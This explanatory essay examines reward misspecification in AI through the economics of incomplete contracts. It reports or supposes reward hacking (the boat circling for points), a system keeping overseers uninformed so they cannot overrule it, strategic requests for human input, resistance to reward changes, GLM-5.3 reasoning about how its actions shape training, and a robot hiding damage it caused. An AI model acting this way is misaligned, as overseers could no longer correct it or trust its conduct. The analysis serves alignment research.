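# Incomplete contracting as a model of reward misspecification in AI alignment

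## The claim that rewards, like contracts, cannot cover everything

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does. A designer supplies a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to every action in every situation, and the training algorithm adjusts the system until its behaviour earns a high total. If the numbers don't match what people want, the system can score highly while doing something nobody wanted. Researchers call this mismatch reward misspecification. Economists and legal scholars know a similar problem from contracts between people. Someone who hires a builder or orders goods has to write down what the other side must do for its money, and almost always leaves things out.

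*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) proposed that AI researchers treat misspecified rewards as a case of incomplete contracts. Dylan Hadfield-Menell is a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield works in law and economics. They posted the paper in April 2018. In slides for a talk that May, *AI Alignment and Incomplete Contracting* (2018), they asked how to build AI systems that can interface with the rules human groups enforce. They then presented a shorter version of the paper at a conference on AI, ethics and society (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019). It keeps the main claims and the table of causes but omits the two examples that follow and some caveats.

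### A contract for peas and a reward for a boat

Economists call the party who delegates a task the principal and the party who carries it out the agent. The principal's ideal is a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that sets the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Courts may enforce the agreement, or people may enforce it by refusing to deal with anyone who breaks it. Under such a contract, the agent always does best for itself by doing what the principal wants.

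An order for 100 pounds of peas gives a weight, a price and perhaps a date. It is an incomplete contract, meaning that it leaves some contingencies or actions uncovered. For example, the peas might arrive two days late, or half of them might be split. A flood might close the road, or the price of peas might triple after signing. A complete contract would set a payment for each of these events and for every combination of them.

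The AI example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand the aim as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for completing the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect performance in the race. Instead, the trained agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward given along the way to make a task easier to learn, and warns that such rewards can change which strategy is best.

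A complete contract is a function *w*(*s*, *a*) that gives the agent's pay for every state of the world *s* and action *a*. A reward function *R*(*s*, *a*) has the same form. If *V*(*s*, *a*) is what the relevant people value, misspecification means that *R* and *V* differ somewhere.

If an order for peas has no clause on floods, a court or the custom of the trade can fill the gap. A reward function, however, returns a number for every case, including the cases its designer never considered, so it has no gaps in that sense. If a robot's reward covers only the boxes it carries, an unbroken vase in its path has a value of zero, which is wrong rather than missing.

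Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's argument runs as follows:

1. A reward function does for an AI system what a contract does for a human agent: it fixes what the agent gains from each action.
2. Complete contracts are routinely impossible to write, or cost more than they are worth.
3. The causes of incomplete contracts have counterparts in the design of rewards.
4. Designers should therefore expect misspecification, and look for the best incomplete reward they can write.

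If rewards cannot cover everything, more careful design will not eliminate misspecification. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield grant that some cases are plain errors but consider those less interesting, and they urge researchers to see the problem as "fundamental and not merely the result of poor engineering". The boat race is therefore a slightly awkward example, since anyone who had watched the boat for a minute could have started rewarding progress round the course.

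A later mathematical result gives this conclusion some independent support. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* defines two reward functions as unhackable if raising the expected total of one can never lower the expected total of the other. Over the set of all stochastic policies (rules for acting that may involve chance), two rewards that rank behaviour differently are unhackable only if one of them rates everything the same. A reward that is merely close to *V* therefore carries no guarantee when the system can search all such policies. For a finite set of policies, however, non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist.

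### Six causes and how well they carry over

The premise about shared causes carries most of the weight, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield support it with a table of six pairs:

| Why contracts are incomplete | Why rewards are misspecified |
|---|---|
| Bounded rationality: nobody can think of every contingency | Bounded rationality, which shows up as negative side effects |
| Costly thinking and drafting | Costly engineering and design |
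| Non-contractibility: the parties cannot describe a thing, or the enforcer cannot verify it | Non-implementability: unsolved learning problems |
| Planned renegotiation | Planned iteration on rewards |
| Planned completion by a third party if a dispute arises | Planned completion by a third party |
| Strategic behaviour | Adversarial blinding, reward preservation |

Bounded rationality limits people who design rewards in much the same way as it limits people who write contracts. OpenAI gave ChatGPT an optional "Nerdy" personality, and a reward signal meant to mark good answers favoured metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", and the habit spread to other modes.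 A penalty for overusing the word would have been easy to write, but nobody foresaw the need for one.

The cost of drafting a contract also has a close parallel in reward design. A buyer of peas leaves out the flood clause because floods are rare and lawyers charge by the hour to draft it. The game already gave OpenAI's researchers a score, and a better measure of racing would presumably have taken extra work. In the same post, OpenAI admits that designers frequently use "imperfect but easily measured proxies".

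The analogy between contracts and rewards is looser for non-contractibility. The economist Oliver Hart's *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017) gives the example of private prisons, whose government contracts cover food, hygiene and health care in some detail but are significantly incomplete on the use of force and the quality of the guards. The counterpart in AI is a reward that nobody knows how to implement. A company might want a hiring system to select for ability and ignore gender and race, but have no direct measure of ability, only old ratings by managers who may not have ignored either. In the prison case, though, both parties may know that the guards are bad, and the difficulty is proving it to an outside enforcer, whereas the hiring system's designer has no outside enforcer to persuade and can't measure ability directly. Better measuring tools reduce both problems. According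 to a VoxEU essay on Hart's work, ownership of long-haul trucks shifted from drivers to trucking firms once on-board computers could monitor how drivers treated the trucks.

Companies revise rewards after seeing the results, much as parties to a contract may plan to renegotiate it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward signal that favoured mentions of goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it had the habit too. These changes involved no negotiation, because OpenAI did not need its model's consent. By contrast, if the owner of a power station wants cleaner coal than the contract specifies, the mine's owner can demand a high price for the change.

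In contract law, a third party can complete a contract when a judge decides what the parties' words require in a case they did not provide for. The closest equivalent in AI training is human feedback, in which people rate behaviour after seeing it. OpenAI's post on the boat race suggests that a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling. But the raters work for the designer and usually judge samples during training, whereas a court is independent of both sides and rules on the actual dispute. This row describes little of engineering practice, but it matters because it leads to the paper's main proposal, that AI systems should draw on law and social norms.

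Strategic behaviour is the most strained of the six parallels. In contracting, a party may keep quiet about a contingency because raising it would reveal private information and worsen the bargain. A reward function has one author and involves no prior bargain, and the longer version of the paper concedes that strategic bargaining carries over less obviously. The two counterparts in the table also differ in who withholds information. In adversarial blinding, the designer deliberately withholds some information from the system, for instance so that it cannot tell plentiful training data from the scarce data that matters. Dewatripont and Maskin's *Contractual contingencies and renegotiation* offers a rough parallel in economics. It identifies conditions in which the owner and manager of a firm both prefer to limit what the owner can monitor, although in that case the principal lacks the information.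 In reward preservation, the AI system would withhold the information. A robot that expects people to rewrite its reward might do this to keep the old one.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* restated the comparison in 2020 and gave three reasons that rewards cannot cover everything: designer error, hard-to-measure sources of value and high engineering cost. These roughly match the first three rows of the table, and they are enough to support the premise.

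### An agent without interests of its own

A human agent has preferences before anyone offers her a contract. She likes money and would rather not work late, and the principal has to design the contract around that. The boat agent had no prior preference for lagoons. Its designers chose its objective, which seems to remove the conflict between principal and agent that economists start from.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that the conflict returns as soon as the stated reward differs from what people value. The system then pursues *R* while people pursue *V*, and either may gain at the other's expense, which makes the situation a strategic game. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system in this position weakly strategic, and the boat agent is an example. A strongly strategic system would rewrite its reward function, alter its hardware or manipulate people. In 2019 the two researchers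 considered the economic lessons for strongly strategic systems more speculative, because nobody knew how, or whether, such systems would develop.

The reply seems right but limited. Much of the economics of incentives requires only that two objectives differ, wherever the agent's objective came from. But human agents still differ from AI systems in some ways. A human agent can turn the job down, and a principal has to pay for stronger incentives, while a designer can increase the numbers in a reward function at no cost. Results that depend on who bears the cost therefore need more care when applied to AI.

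The reply also assumes that a trained system pursues its reward. Training favours behaviour that scored well, but a model might have learned to serve its users and scored well as a result. Researchers at OpenAI test for this by giving a model a belief about what the grader (the process that assigns its reward) prefers, then making that preference conflict with what the user or the company's leadership wants. A model that sides with the grader is weakly strategic in the literal sense, but one that sides with the user is not, and its faults may need a different explanation.

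### Maskin and Tirole's challenge

Economists generally agree that real contracts are incomplete but disagree about why, and the answer affects what carries over to AI. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, lists the usual explanations: a court cannot verify some facts, the parties cannot foresee or describe others, and writing everything down is expensive. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, challenge the second explanation. They argue that people care about events only for their payoffs, so two parties who cannot list future events can still write a contract in terms of future payoffs and fill in the physical details when the time comes. If the parties can assign probabilities to those payoffs, then under fairly general conditions their inability to describe the events does not make them worse off.

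In their simplest case, a buyer will need a good next year, but neither the buyer nor the seller knows yet which one. The right good will be worth *v* to the buyer, and any other good will be worth nothing. The contract lets the seller describe a good when the time comes, and the buyer pays *v* if they accept it and nothing if they refuse. The seller does best by offering the right good, even though no clause in the contract describes it.

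In harder cases the parties must also report what things cost them or are worth to them, and they may lie. Maskin and Tirole handle this with challenges and fines. Hart explains the method with the coal mine, to which I have added invented numbers. Suppose the manager's payment rises with the cost she announces, and she announces 100 when her true cost is 60. The power station challenges her and names 60. She must then pay a large fine to a third party, and she is offered the chance to supply coal at 80, halfway between the two figures. She would profit at that price only if she had lied, so supplying the coal exposes the lie, and the power station collects the fine. If her cost really were 100, she would refuse, and the power station would owe a fine for its false challenge. Because she foresees this, she announces 60 from the start.

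Hart knew of no contract that used such a mechanism eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole published theirs, and he concluded that real parties are not fully rational. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, had already pointed to a tension in the standard models between full rationality and transaction costs. Maskin concedes that real people may be unable to forecast payoffs, and he stresses that the theorem does not solve the problem of unverifiable facts. In the short version of their paper, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the 1999 paper only for terms that an enforcer cannot verify at reasonable cost, so the theorem does not affect that row of their table, though it does bear on the row about bounded rationality.

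Human feedback looks a little like a contract over payoffs, because the designer need not describe good behaviour in advance if someone can recognise it later. But reward design often does not meet the theorem's conditions. Maskin and Tirole assume that both parties learn the true state of the world once it arrives, while a human rater often sees less of what happened than the system did. They also assume that the parties settle the details before the final action, but a deployed system mostly acts without waiting for anyone to value the new situation. The theorem also requires fines that the parties want to avoid. For an AI system, a fine is part of the reward function, so someone has to set it correctly too.

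Maskin and Tirole also name an exception close to the AI case. Their theorem requires that the contract give the parties the same welfare in any two states that differ only in things neither of them cares about, and they note that the standard principal-agent model violates this. For example, a worker's widgets might come out blue if he works and red if he shirks, while their quality depends partly on luck. The buyer doesn't care about colour, but paying by colour would be ideal because it rewards effort without exposing the worker to bad luck. Once the widget exists, though, its colour affects nobody's payoff, so no scheme of challenges can get the parties to reveal it, and they must have thought of it beforehand. The parallel is imperfect because an AI system has no distaste for effort or fear of risk. But a designer who wants to tell a real success from a gamed score relies on the same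 kind of incidental evidence, such as a log of the boat's route, and has to think of collecting it in advance.

The inability to list every event is therefore a weaker reason for incompleteness than it first appears. Poor forecasts of payoffs and things nobody can measure or verify are stronger reasons, and reward designers often face both. OpenAI's researchers failed to foresee the lagoon, but they also wrongly expected a high score to mean a well-run race. That second mistake was about payoffs, the one thing Maskin and Tirole's argument requires the parties to foresee.

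## What economics says about designing an incomplete reward

A designer who cannot write a complete reward still has to choose an incomplete one. Economists have studied the same problem in contracts since at least the 1980s, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow five of their results. Two apply to existing, weakly strategic systems, and three apply to strongly strategic systems that might resist changes to their rewards.

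### Selling the firm to a photo tagger

Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer, and the book sells so well that a second print run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't mention a second run, Grossman and Hart (1986) argue in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* that the decision belongs to whoever owns the printing press. They treat ownership as the right to control everything about an asset that its owner has not signed away.

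In their model the two sides always reach a deal on the second run, and any loss comes from decisions made before they bargain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that promoting the book before publication would cost the publisher 30 and make a second run worth 50. If the printer owns the press and the two split the gain equally, the publisher gets back only 25, so it skips the promotion. If the publisher owns the press, it keeps all 50, so it promotes the book. But then the printer's manager has less to gain from setting up the plant well, because he no longer has a press to bargain with. Neither arrangement is perfect, and the better one gives control to the party whose non-contractible decisions affect joint profit more.

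Grossman and Hart compared this prediction with the American insurance industry, where either the agent or the company may own the list of clients. Property and casualty insurance, such as car and fire insurance, comes up for renewal often, and renewal depends on how well the agent looks after the client, so the agent should own the list. Life insurance clients seldom switch, so the company should own it. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65 percent of premiums in property and casualty insurance but about 12 percent in life insurance.

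If the agent's decisions matter far more than the principal's, the best arrangement may be to sell the agent the firm. An owner earns the firm's profit, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield interpret selling the firm to an AI system as rewarding the system for the wider returns to which its task contributes. In their example of software that tags photographs on a social network, the reward might include the size of the network, advertising revenue, success in recruiting and keeping employees, and a penalty for bad publicity. Google's algorithms once tagged black people as gorillas. Under a reward for accurate tags, this could be just one error among many, but the tag offended widely shared values and so probably made all the wider measures slightly worse.

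This proposal borrows more of Grossman and Hart's wording than of their theorem. They distinguish ownership from pay. A shoemaker may earn the same amount per shoe whether he sews at home or on a factory owner's machines. Ownership adds control, but the proposal would not give the photo tagger control of the network. Their model also assumes that no contract can transfer one manager's benefits to the other. If a contract could do that, they note, the conflict of interest would disappear and ownership would not matter. Rewarding a system on advertising revenue is such a transfer.

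A closer precedent appears elsewhere in the longer version of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's paper, where an agent who privately knows a project's cost buys the project for a lump sum and keeps all the returns. This gives her every reason to choose well if she does not mind risk and can afford the price. An AI system meets both conditions trivially, because the designer can set its reward equal to the returns and charge it nothing.

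It remains unclear whether the returns are the right thing to maximise. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield equate selling the firm with giving a robot "the true human utility function", but profit is not the same as human utility. The longer version of their paper sets out the standard case for relying on markets, which is that if markets are complete and perfectly competitive, trade leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. Even then, people who start with little have little influence on the outcome, and real markets cannot fully price some things, such as fair treatment. The gorilla tag hurt Google because the public found out and cared. A tagger that slighted a small group with no access to the press would do Google almost no harm, and hiding a mistake would avoid the penalty for bad publicity just as effectively as preventing the mistake.

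Profit is therefore also a proxy objective, a stated objective that covers only some of what the principal values. It is broader than tagging accuracy and can reflect errors that nobody thought to list, but a single tag affects profit so little that a system would struggle to learn from it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's other example goes beyond profit. They write that selling Facebook to its news feed would mean giving the feed's algorithms the broad set of values that users and advertisers hold. But a designer who could do that would already have solved the original problem.

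### Why a weaker reward can work better

A designer can weaken a narrow reward instead of widening it. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) studied agents who have several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. In one of their examples, a bonus for test scores draws a teacher's time towards test preparation and away from creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. The school may do better to pay a fixed salary, even though a salary gives no extra reward for good teaching.

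The effect depends on the two tasks being substitutes, which *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines as tasks where effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. Suppose a teacher puts effort *x* into test preparation and *y* into creative work, at a personal cost of ½*x*² + ½*y*² + ½*xy*. The last term makes each task more tiring the more she does of the other. Professional pride is worth 3 to her for each unit of either effort, and the school adds a bonus *b* for each unit of *x*. She raises each effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings her, so *x* + ½*y* = 3 + *b* and *y* + ½*x* = 3. These numbers are invented, as is the school's view that creative work matters three times as much as test preparation:

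| Bonus *b* | Test preparation *x* | Creative work *y* | Value to the school, *x* + 3*y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The teacher works harder with the bonus, but the school is worse off. Even before subtracting the cost of the bonus, the school would gain only if creative work were worth less than twice as much as test preparation.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) describe a repair shop that pays its mechanics for each completed repair, which gives them a reason to tell customers that working cars need repairs. This distortion would occur even if the mechanics did not mind the effort, because the measure counts needless repairs the same as necessary ones. The repair shop is a closer analogy to the boat in the lagoon than the teacher is.

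Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that what looks like a single task for an AI system is usually several. A robot sent for coffee also has to avoid hurting anyone in the break room. A designer can reasonably reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is difficult to reward the car for accommodating other drivers so that traffic keeps moving. A strong reward for speed will outweigh an unreliable reward for cooperation. The designer may therefore do better to weaken the speed reward, or even to leave an easily measured outcome unrewarded. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds directly on Holmström and Milgrom, while *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* does not discuss effort or traffic.

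A car does not get tired, so it lacks the teacher's reason for neglecting creative work, but every gap it leaves for another driver delays it by a second or two. More importantly, a teacher on a fixed salary still does some creative work because she cares about it, while a system that learns only from its reward has no such motive. If the reward depends only on speed, halving it changes nothing, because the same driving still earns the most. The system also learns nothing from a constant reward, the counterpart of the fixed salary. Weakening the reward for speed helps only if something else favors considerate driving, such as a second reward term, even a noisy one, or good habits the system has already learned from recordings of considerate drivers. For AI, Holmström and Milgrom's lesson is therefore mainly about the relative weights of different rewards.

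### Authority, signals and buyouts

The remaining three results assume an agent that anticipates what its principal will do. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. For example, a head office may have the right to choose the site of a new shop, yet approve whatever the regional manager recommends because only she has studied the sites. If the head office studies them too, it may overrule her, so she has less reason to do the research. The head office can therefore gain by not studying the sites, because this makes its promise not to interfere believable.

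Models of AI systems with an off switch generally have the system predict human intervention from past human behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield infer from Aghion and Tirole that the system's beliefs about what people know should matter as well. A system that expects informed people to overrule it has a reason to keep them uninformed. This part of the analogy with economics seems sound, since it requires only that the system score higher on its own reward when nobody intervenes.

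The advice to stay ignorant applies poorly to AI systems. Head office wants to preserve the manager's motivation because research takes her time and effort, but an AI system is deterred from research only as far as its reward function penalizes that research. Head office can also accept a mediocre site, whereas people who do not yet know whether a system is aligned would, by staying ignorant, give up their means of finding out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat this as a trade-off between meaningful oversight and performance, and ask whether people could hold information about a robot that the robot ignores.

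Michael Spence (1973) considered an employer who cannot tell which applicants are able. Suppose the employer pays 100 to anyone with a degree and 60 to anyone without. Able applicants would need 20 to make up for the effort of earning a degree, and others would need 50. (These numbers are invented too.) The degree raises pay by 40, so only able applicants get one, and it reveals their ability even if it taught them nothing.

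Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a robot's willingness to ask for human input could signal that it is well aligned. When a person overrides its preferred action, a badly aligned robot loses more, by its own reward, than a well aligned one. But they point out that a strategic system could ask often about actions where it agrees with people or has little to lose, and go ahead without asking where it disagrees most. They suggest that a better design would respond to the substance of the actions as well as the number of requests. Someone would then have to notice when the system has failed to ask about something important, though, and that takes much of the knowledge the signal was supposed to replace.

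Spence's result also depends on how much the degree raises pay. If it raised pay by 60, everyone would get one, and employers could not use it to tell workers apart. A misaligned system might gain more from being trusted than an aligned system does, because it has more to do once people stop checking, so asking for help many times could still be worthwhile for it.

The fifth result, which Hart showed in 1988, is that when a principal has to pay an agent to change a contract, the old contract sets the terms of the renegotiation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that people may similarly have to buy a strongly strategic system out of its first reward. Suppose such a system expects to earn 100 under the old reward, and that its behaviour under the new one would be worth only 40 by the old measure. A payment of 60 leaves it indifferent. If the payment were 50, it would gain by preventing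 the change, and if it were 70, it would gain by provoking the change. The system might also act in advance to increase the payment required, so the designer should consider the buyout when writing the first reward. Payment may be unnecessary if the system treats its stated reward as an uncertain estimate of what people want, because it may then value their corrections.

Developers need no such bargain today, but a model could still try to influence its retraining. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), published with the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its actions will shape future models. Højmark and Newman noticed this reasoning in transcripts of standard behavioural evaluations that did not mention training, and they had not tried to elicit it.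 In some transcripts, the model reasons that training could reinforce a misaligned action and make similar actions more likely later, and it takes this into account when deciding how to act. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning.

A system would need this kind of reasoning to preserve its reward strategically, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagined in 2018. However, the observation does not show that GLM-5.3 has goals its developers would reject, because the model appears to treat the goals it is protecting as the ones they intended. It also does not show that such reasoning has stopped training from changing a goal, or that the model would trade its cooperation for anything. The transcripts contain no bargains, which are what the economics of renegotiation studies.

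### How much an omitted attribute can cost

None of the five results gives the size of the loss from an incomplete reward. Simon Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world *s* is a list of *L* attributes, and a person's utility *U* rises with every one of them. A constraint *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* also rises with every attribute, limits how high the attributes can go together. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designer gives a robot a proxy objective that depends on only *J* < *L* of the attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step, raising the proxy as high as the constraint allows.

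Their illustration is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The designer rewards only the first two, which are easier to measure. The states in the table below are invented, not Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, and keep every attribute at zero or above. They show one path the system could take:

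| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy (first two) | Utility (all four) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while utility rises at first, reaches the highest value the constraint permits, and then falls below its starting value. A designer who watched only revenue and engagement would see steady progress.

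Theorem 1 explains the two zeros in the last row. If a proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it covers, and the world settles into a final state, then every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If diversity were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise revenue, so the state would not be final. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that such an outcome need not be bad.

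Theorem 2 gives the condition for unlimited losses. For every utility level *u*, the set of states that satisfy the constraint and have utility of at least *u* must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns tend to ensure. Suppose the condition holds, and take any *u*, however low, any proxy of the kind in Theorem 1, and any attribute the proxy doesn't mention. If that attribute's floor is low enough, fully optimising the proxy drives utility down to *u* or lower. (If the proxy never settles at a limit, utility may recover at times, but it keeps falling back.) If the condition fails, this guarantee fails for some proxy.

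"Arbitrarily low" utility therefore requires floors far below zero. In the table, the total loss is less than 2. Lower floors would not make this example much worse, because squares grow again below zero, and a negative amount of diversity would use up resources rather than free them. Utility can fall much further under a different constraint. Suppose utility is *x* + *y*, *e*ˣ + *e*ʸ can be at most 2, and the starting point is (0, 0), where utility is 0. A robot rewarded for *x* alone can raise *x* only to about 0.7, but it will push *y* all the way down to its floor for the last tiny gain in *x*. With a floor of −100 on *y*, utility ends at about −99.3, and with a floor of −1,000, at about −999.3. How alarming the theorem is in practice thus depends on how bad the neglected thing can get. The variety in a feed cannot fall below zero, but it is much harder to say how low a community's well-being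 can go.

Theorem 2 also assumes that nobody intervenes, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose remedies that relax the set-up. One is to limit the robot's impact by making it hold every unmentioned attribute constant. If the proxy matches utility under that restriction, any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. But the restriction can also rule out gains. At (1, 1, 7, 7), diversity and well-being already take up 98 of the available 100, so a robot that must hold them constant cannot improve revenue and engagement at all. In practice, the robot would also have to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed.

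The other remedy is to update the proxy at regular intervals. This fails if the robot might destroy any amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, because the only safe instruction is then to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces an unmentioned attribute only to increase the ones in its proxy. The person chooses the *J* attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility an attribute currently adds per unit of resources it uses. Raising that proxy also raises utility while the state remains close enough to the current one, so the person must revise the proxy before the robot changes the state too much. The person can continue doing this until the *J* + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive.

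In the content example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its level. At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for the other two, so the designer's original proxy was the right one. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1, and the designer should stop because the same proxy is a bad guide for the second half of the path.

Combining the remedies does better still, reaching the best possible state under the model's assumptions. The person names only the most and the least sensitive attributes, holds the rest constant, and repeats. From (1, 1, 7, 7), trading diversity for revenue gives (5, 1, 5, 7), and trading well-being for engagement then gives (5, 5, 5, 5).

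To update the proxy, someone has to know the current level of each attribute and how much it matters at that level. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe community well-being as extremely challenging to measure, which is one reason to leave it out of the proxy. Updating also works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't hinder them when they try to change its objective.

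## How law and social norms fill the gaps

Updating a proxy works only if someone notices what it leaves out. People who write contracts also miss things, but courts and custom can fill many of the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe this dependence on outside institutions as their core contribution, and they want AI researchers to build systems that can draw on them too.

### What a contract leaves to others

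A relational contract is an agreement that depends on more than its text and the courts, though economists and legal scholars use the term differently. Economists such as Jonathan Levin (2003) use it for an agreement that the parties keep because they value the continuing relationship. In an invented example, a shop promises a farmer a bonus of 10 for tasty peas, and no court can verify taste. The shop gains 4 from each later season of dealing with the farmer, and each season there is an 80 percent chance that the relationship will last into the next. If breaking the promise would end the relationship, the shop stands to lose 4 × (0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 16, so it pays the bonus. If the chance were 60 percent, it would stand to lose only 6, so it would keep the 10. The farmer would foresee this and make no effort to grow tasty peas.

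Legal scholars in the tradition of Stewart Macaulay (1963) and Ian Macneil (1974) use a broader notion of sanctions, which includes guilt and shame, and hold that some of the parties' obligations come from outside the contract's text. Macneil wrote that "a promise made and a promise heard are two different things", so promises alone could never settle everything. An implied term is an obligation that law or custom adds to a contract. For example, the buyer need not pay for rotten peas, even though the order for peas does not mention rot.

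The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1985) urged economists to see contracts as embedded in social structure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw the same lesson for AI. Outside institutions enforce contract terms and also supply them, by interpreting unclear wording and filling gaps. An AI designer needs less help with enforcement, because training already adjusts a system towards its reward. The designer's difficulty is knowing what the reward should contain, so the legal version of relational contracting is more useful here.

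### A vase in the robot's path

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When it starts work, a vase of water stands in its path. The robot is rewarded only for moving boxes, so it ignores the vase and knocks it over.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a woman hired on the same terms. She earns a fixed sum per box, her contract does not mention vases, and there were none in the room when she signed it. When the vase appears, she walks around it. If she broke it, her employer might charge her for it or fire her, other employers might hear about it, and she would probably feel ashamed. She can work out for herself that her contract has an implied term against breaking things.

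The employer and the worker both rely on law and social norms to fill the gaps when they sign a contract. The employer can forget to mention vases and still expect the worker to avoid them. She can expect the unwritten terms to be reasonable, for example that she doesn't have to finish the job if he locks her out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call the structure behind these expectations a normative social order, a stable pattern in which members of a group share a classification of which acts are punishable and enforce it.

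Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield vary the example to show how a rule against breaking vases, or a general penalty for disturbing the surroundings, would fail. In one version, the worker cannot move all the boxes by the deadline without knocking over the vase, and the right choice depends on how much the people concerned care about the deadline and the vase. In another, the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, and nobody cares about the vase. A robot with either the rule or the penalty would take the long way round while the patients waited. An exception for medical emergencies would fix that case but not the next, in which the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and hinder their recovery.

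Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that writing all of a community's norms into a system is as impossible as writing a complete contract. That seems right, but a partial list could still be useful, since even a crude rule against breaking things would give the right result for most vases.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment must also use "normative resources external to the reward structure designed for any particular application". These norms would supplement a designed reward rather than replace it. The vase example shows how people cope with incomplete contracts, but not that every robust method must work the same way. They offer no proof of the conjecture, although by the end of the paper they write that alignment will "inevitably" require tools of this kind.

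### Predicting a sanction and giving it weight

The conjecture requires two abilities. A system must predict which actions a community would sanction, and it must count that prediction against the action. As a simplified version of a proposal that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make only in words, a designer could replace the reward *R*(*s*, *a*) with

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *k* · *p*(*s*, *a*)

where *p* is the system's estimate of the probability that the community would judge action *a* wrongful in state *s*, and *k* is the weight it gives to that judgement. Suppose that going straight through the vase saves time worth 1. If *k* is 10 and *p* is 0.9, the penalty is 9, and the robot goes round. If the boxes contain urgent medical equipment and *p* falls to 0.05, the penalty is 0.5, and it goes straight through. But if *k* were only 0.5, the robot would break the ordinary vase as well, despite correctly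 predicting that people would object.

Someone still has to choose *k*, and a system that searches for high rewards may find cases where its estimate of *p* is too low. The proposal replaces a long list of values with a predictor and a weight, and a designer can get either wrong.

Much of the pressure on people to follow laws and norms comes from others, who may sue them for damages or refuse to hire them again. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think such penalties would be difficult to transfer to AI. A robot has no wages to lose, and a fine affects its behaviour only if its reward function includes money. They therefore turn to the penalties that people impose on themselves. Adam Smith (1759) described an "impartial spectator", an imagined observer through whose eyes people judge their own conduct. Developmental psychologists have found that very young children who have just learned a game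 spontaneously criticise anyone who breaks its arbitrary rules. A machine's equivalent would be a built-in loss whenever it predicts that people would judge its action wrongful.

Smith's spectator considers whether an act deserves blame, even if nobody will ever blame it. By contrast, a robot that minimised the punishment it expected might break the vase when nobody was there and then hide the pieces. In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield-Menell, Hadfield and Rakshit Trivedi call an agent normatively competent if it can anticipate and avoid sanctions, and normatively compliant if it keeps to the community's classification even when it is unlikely to be punished. To measure compliance, they propose "sanction regret", roughly the number of extra sanctionable acts an agent commits compared with someone who follows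 the group's established pattern. This includes acts that nobody notices, so the robot that hides the pieces would be competent but would score badly on compliance.

### Why preferences may not be enough

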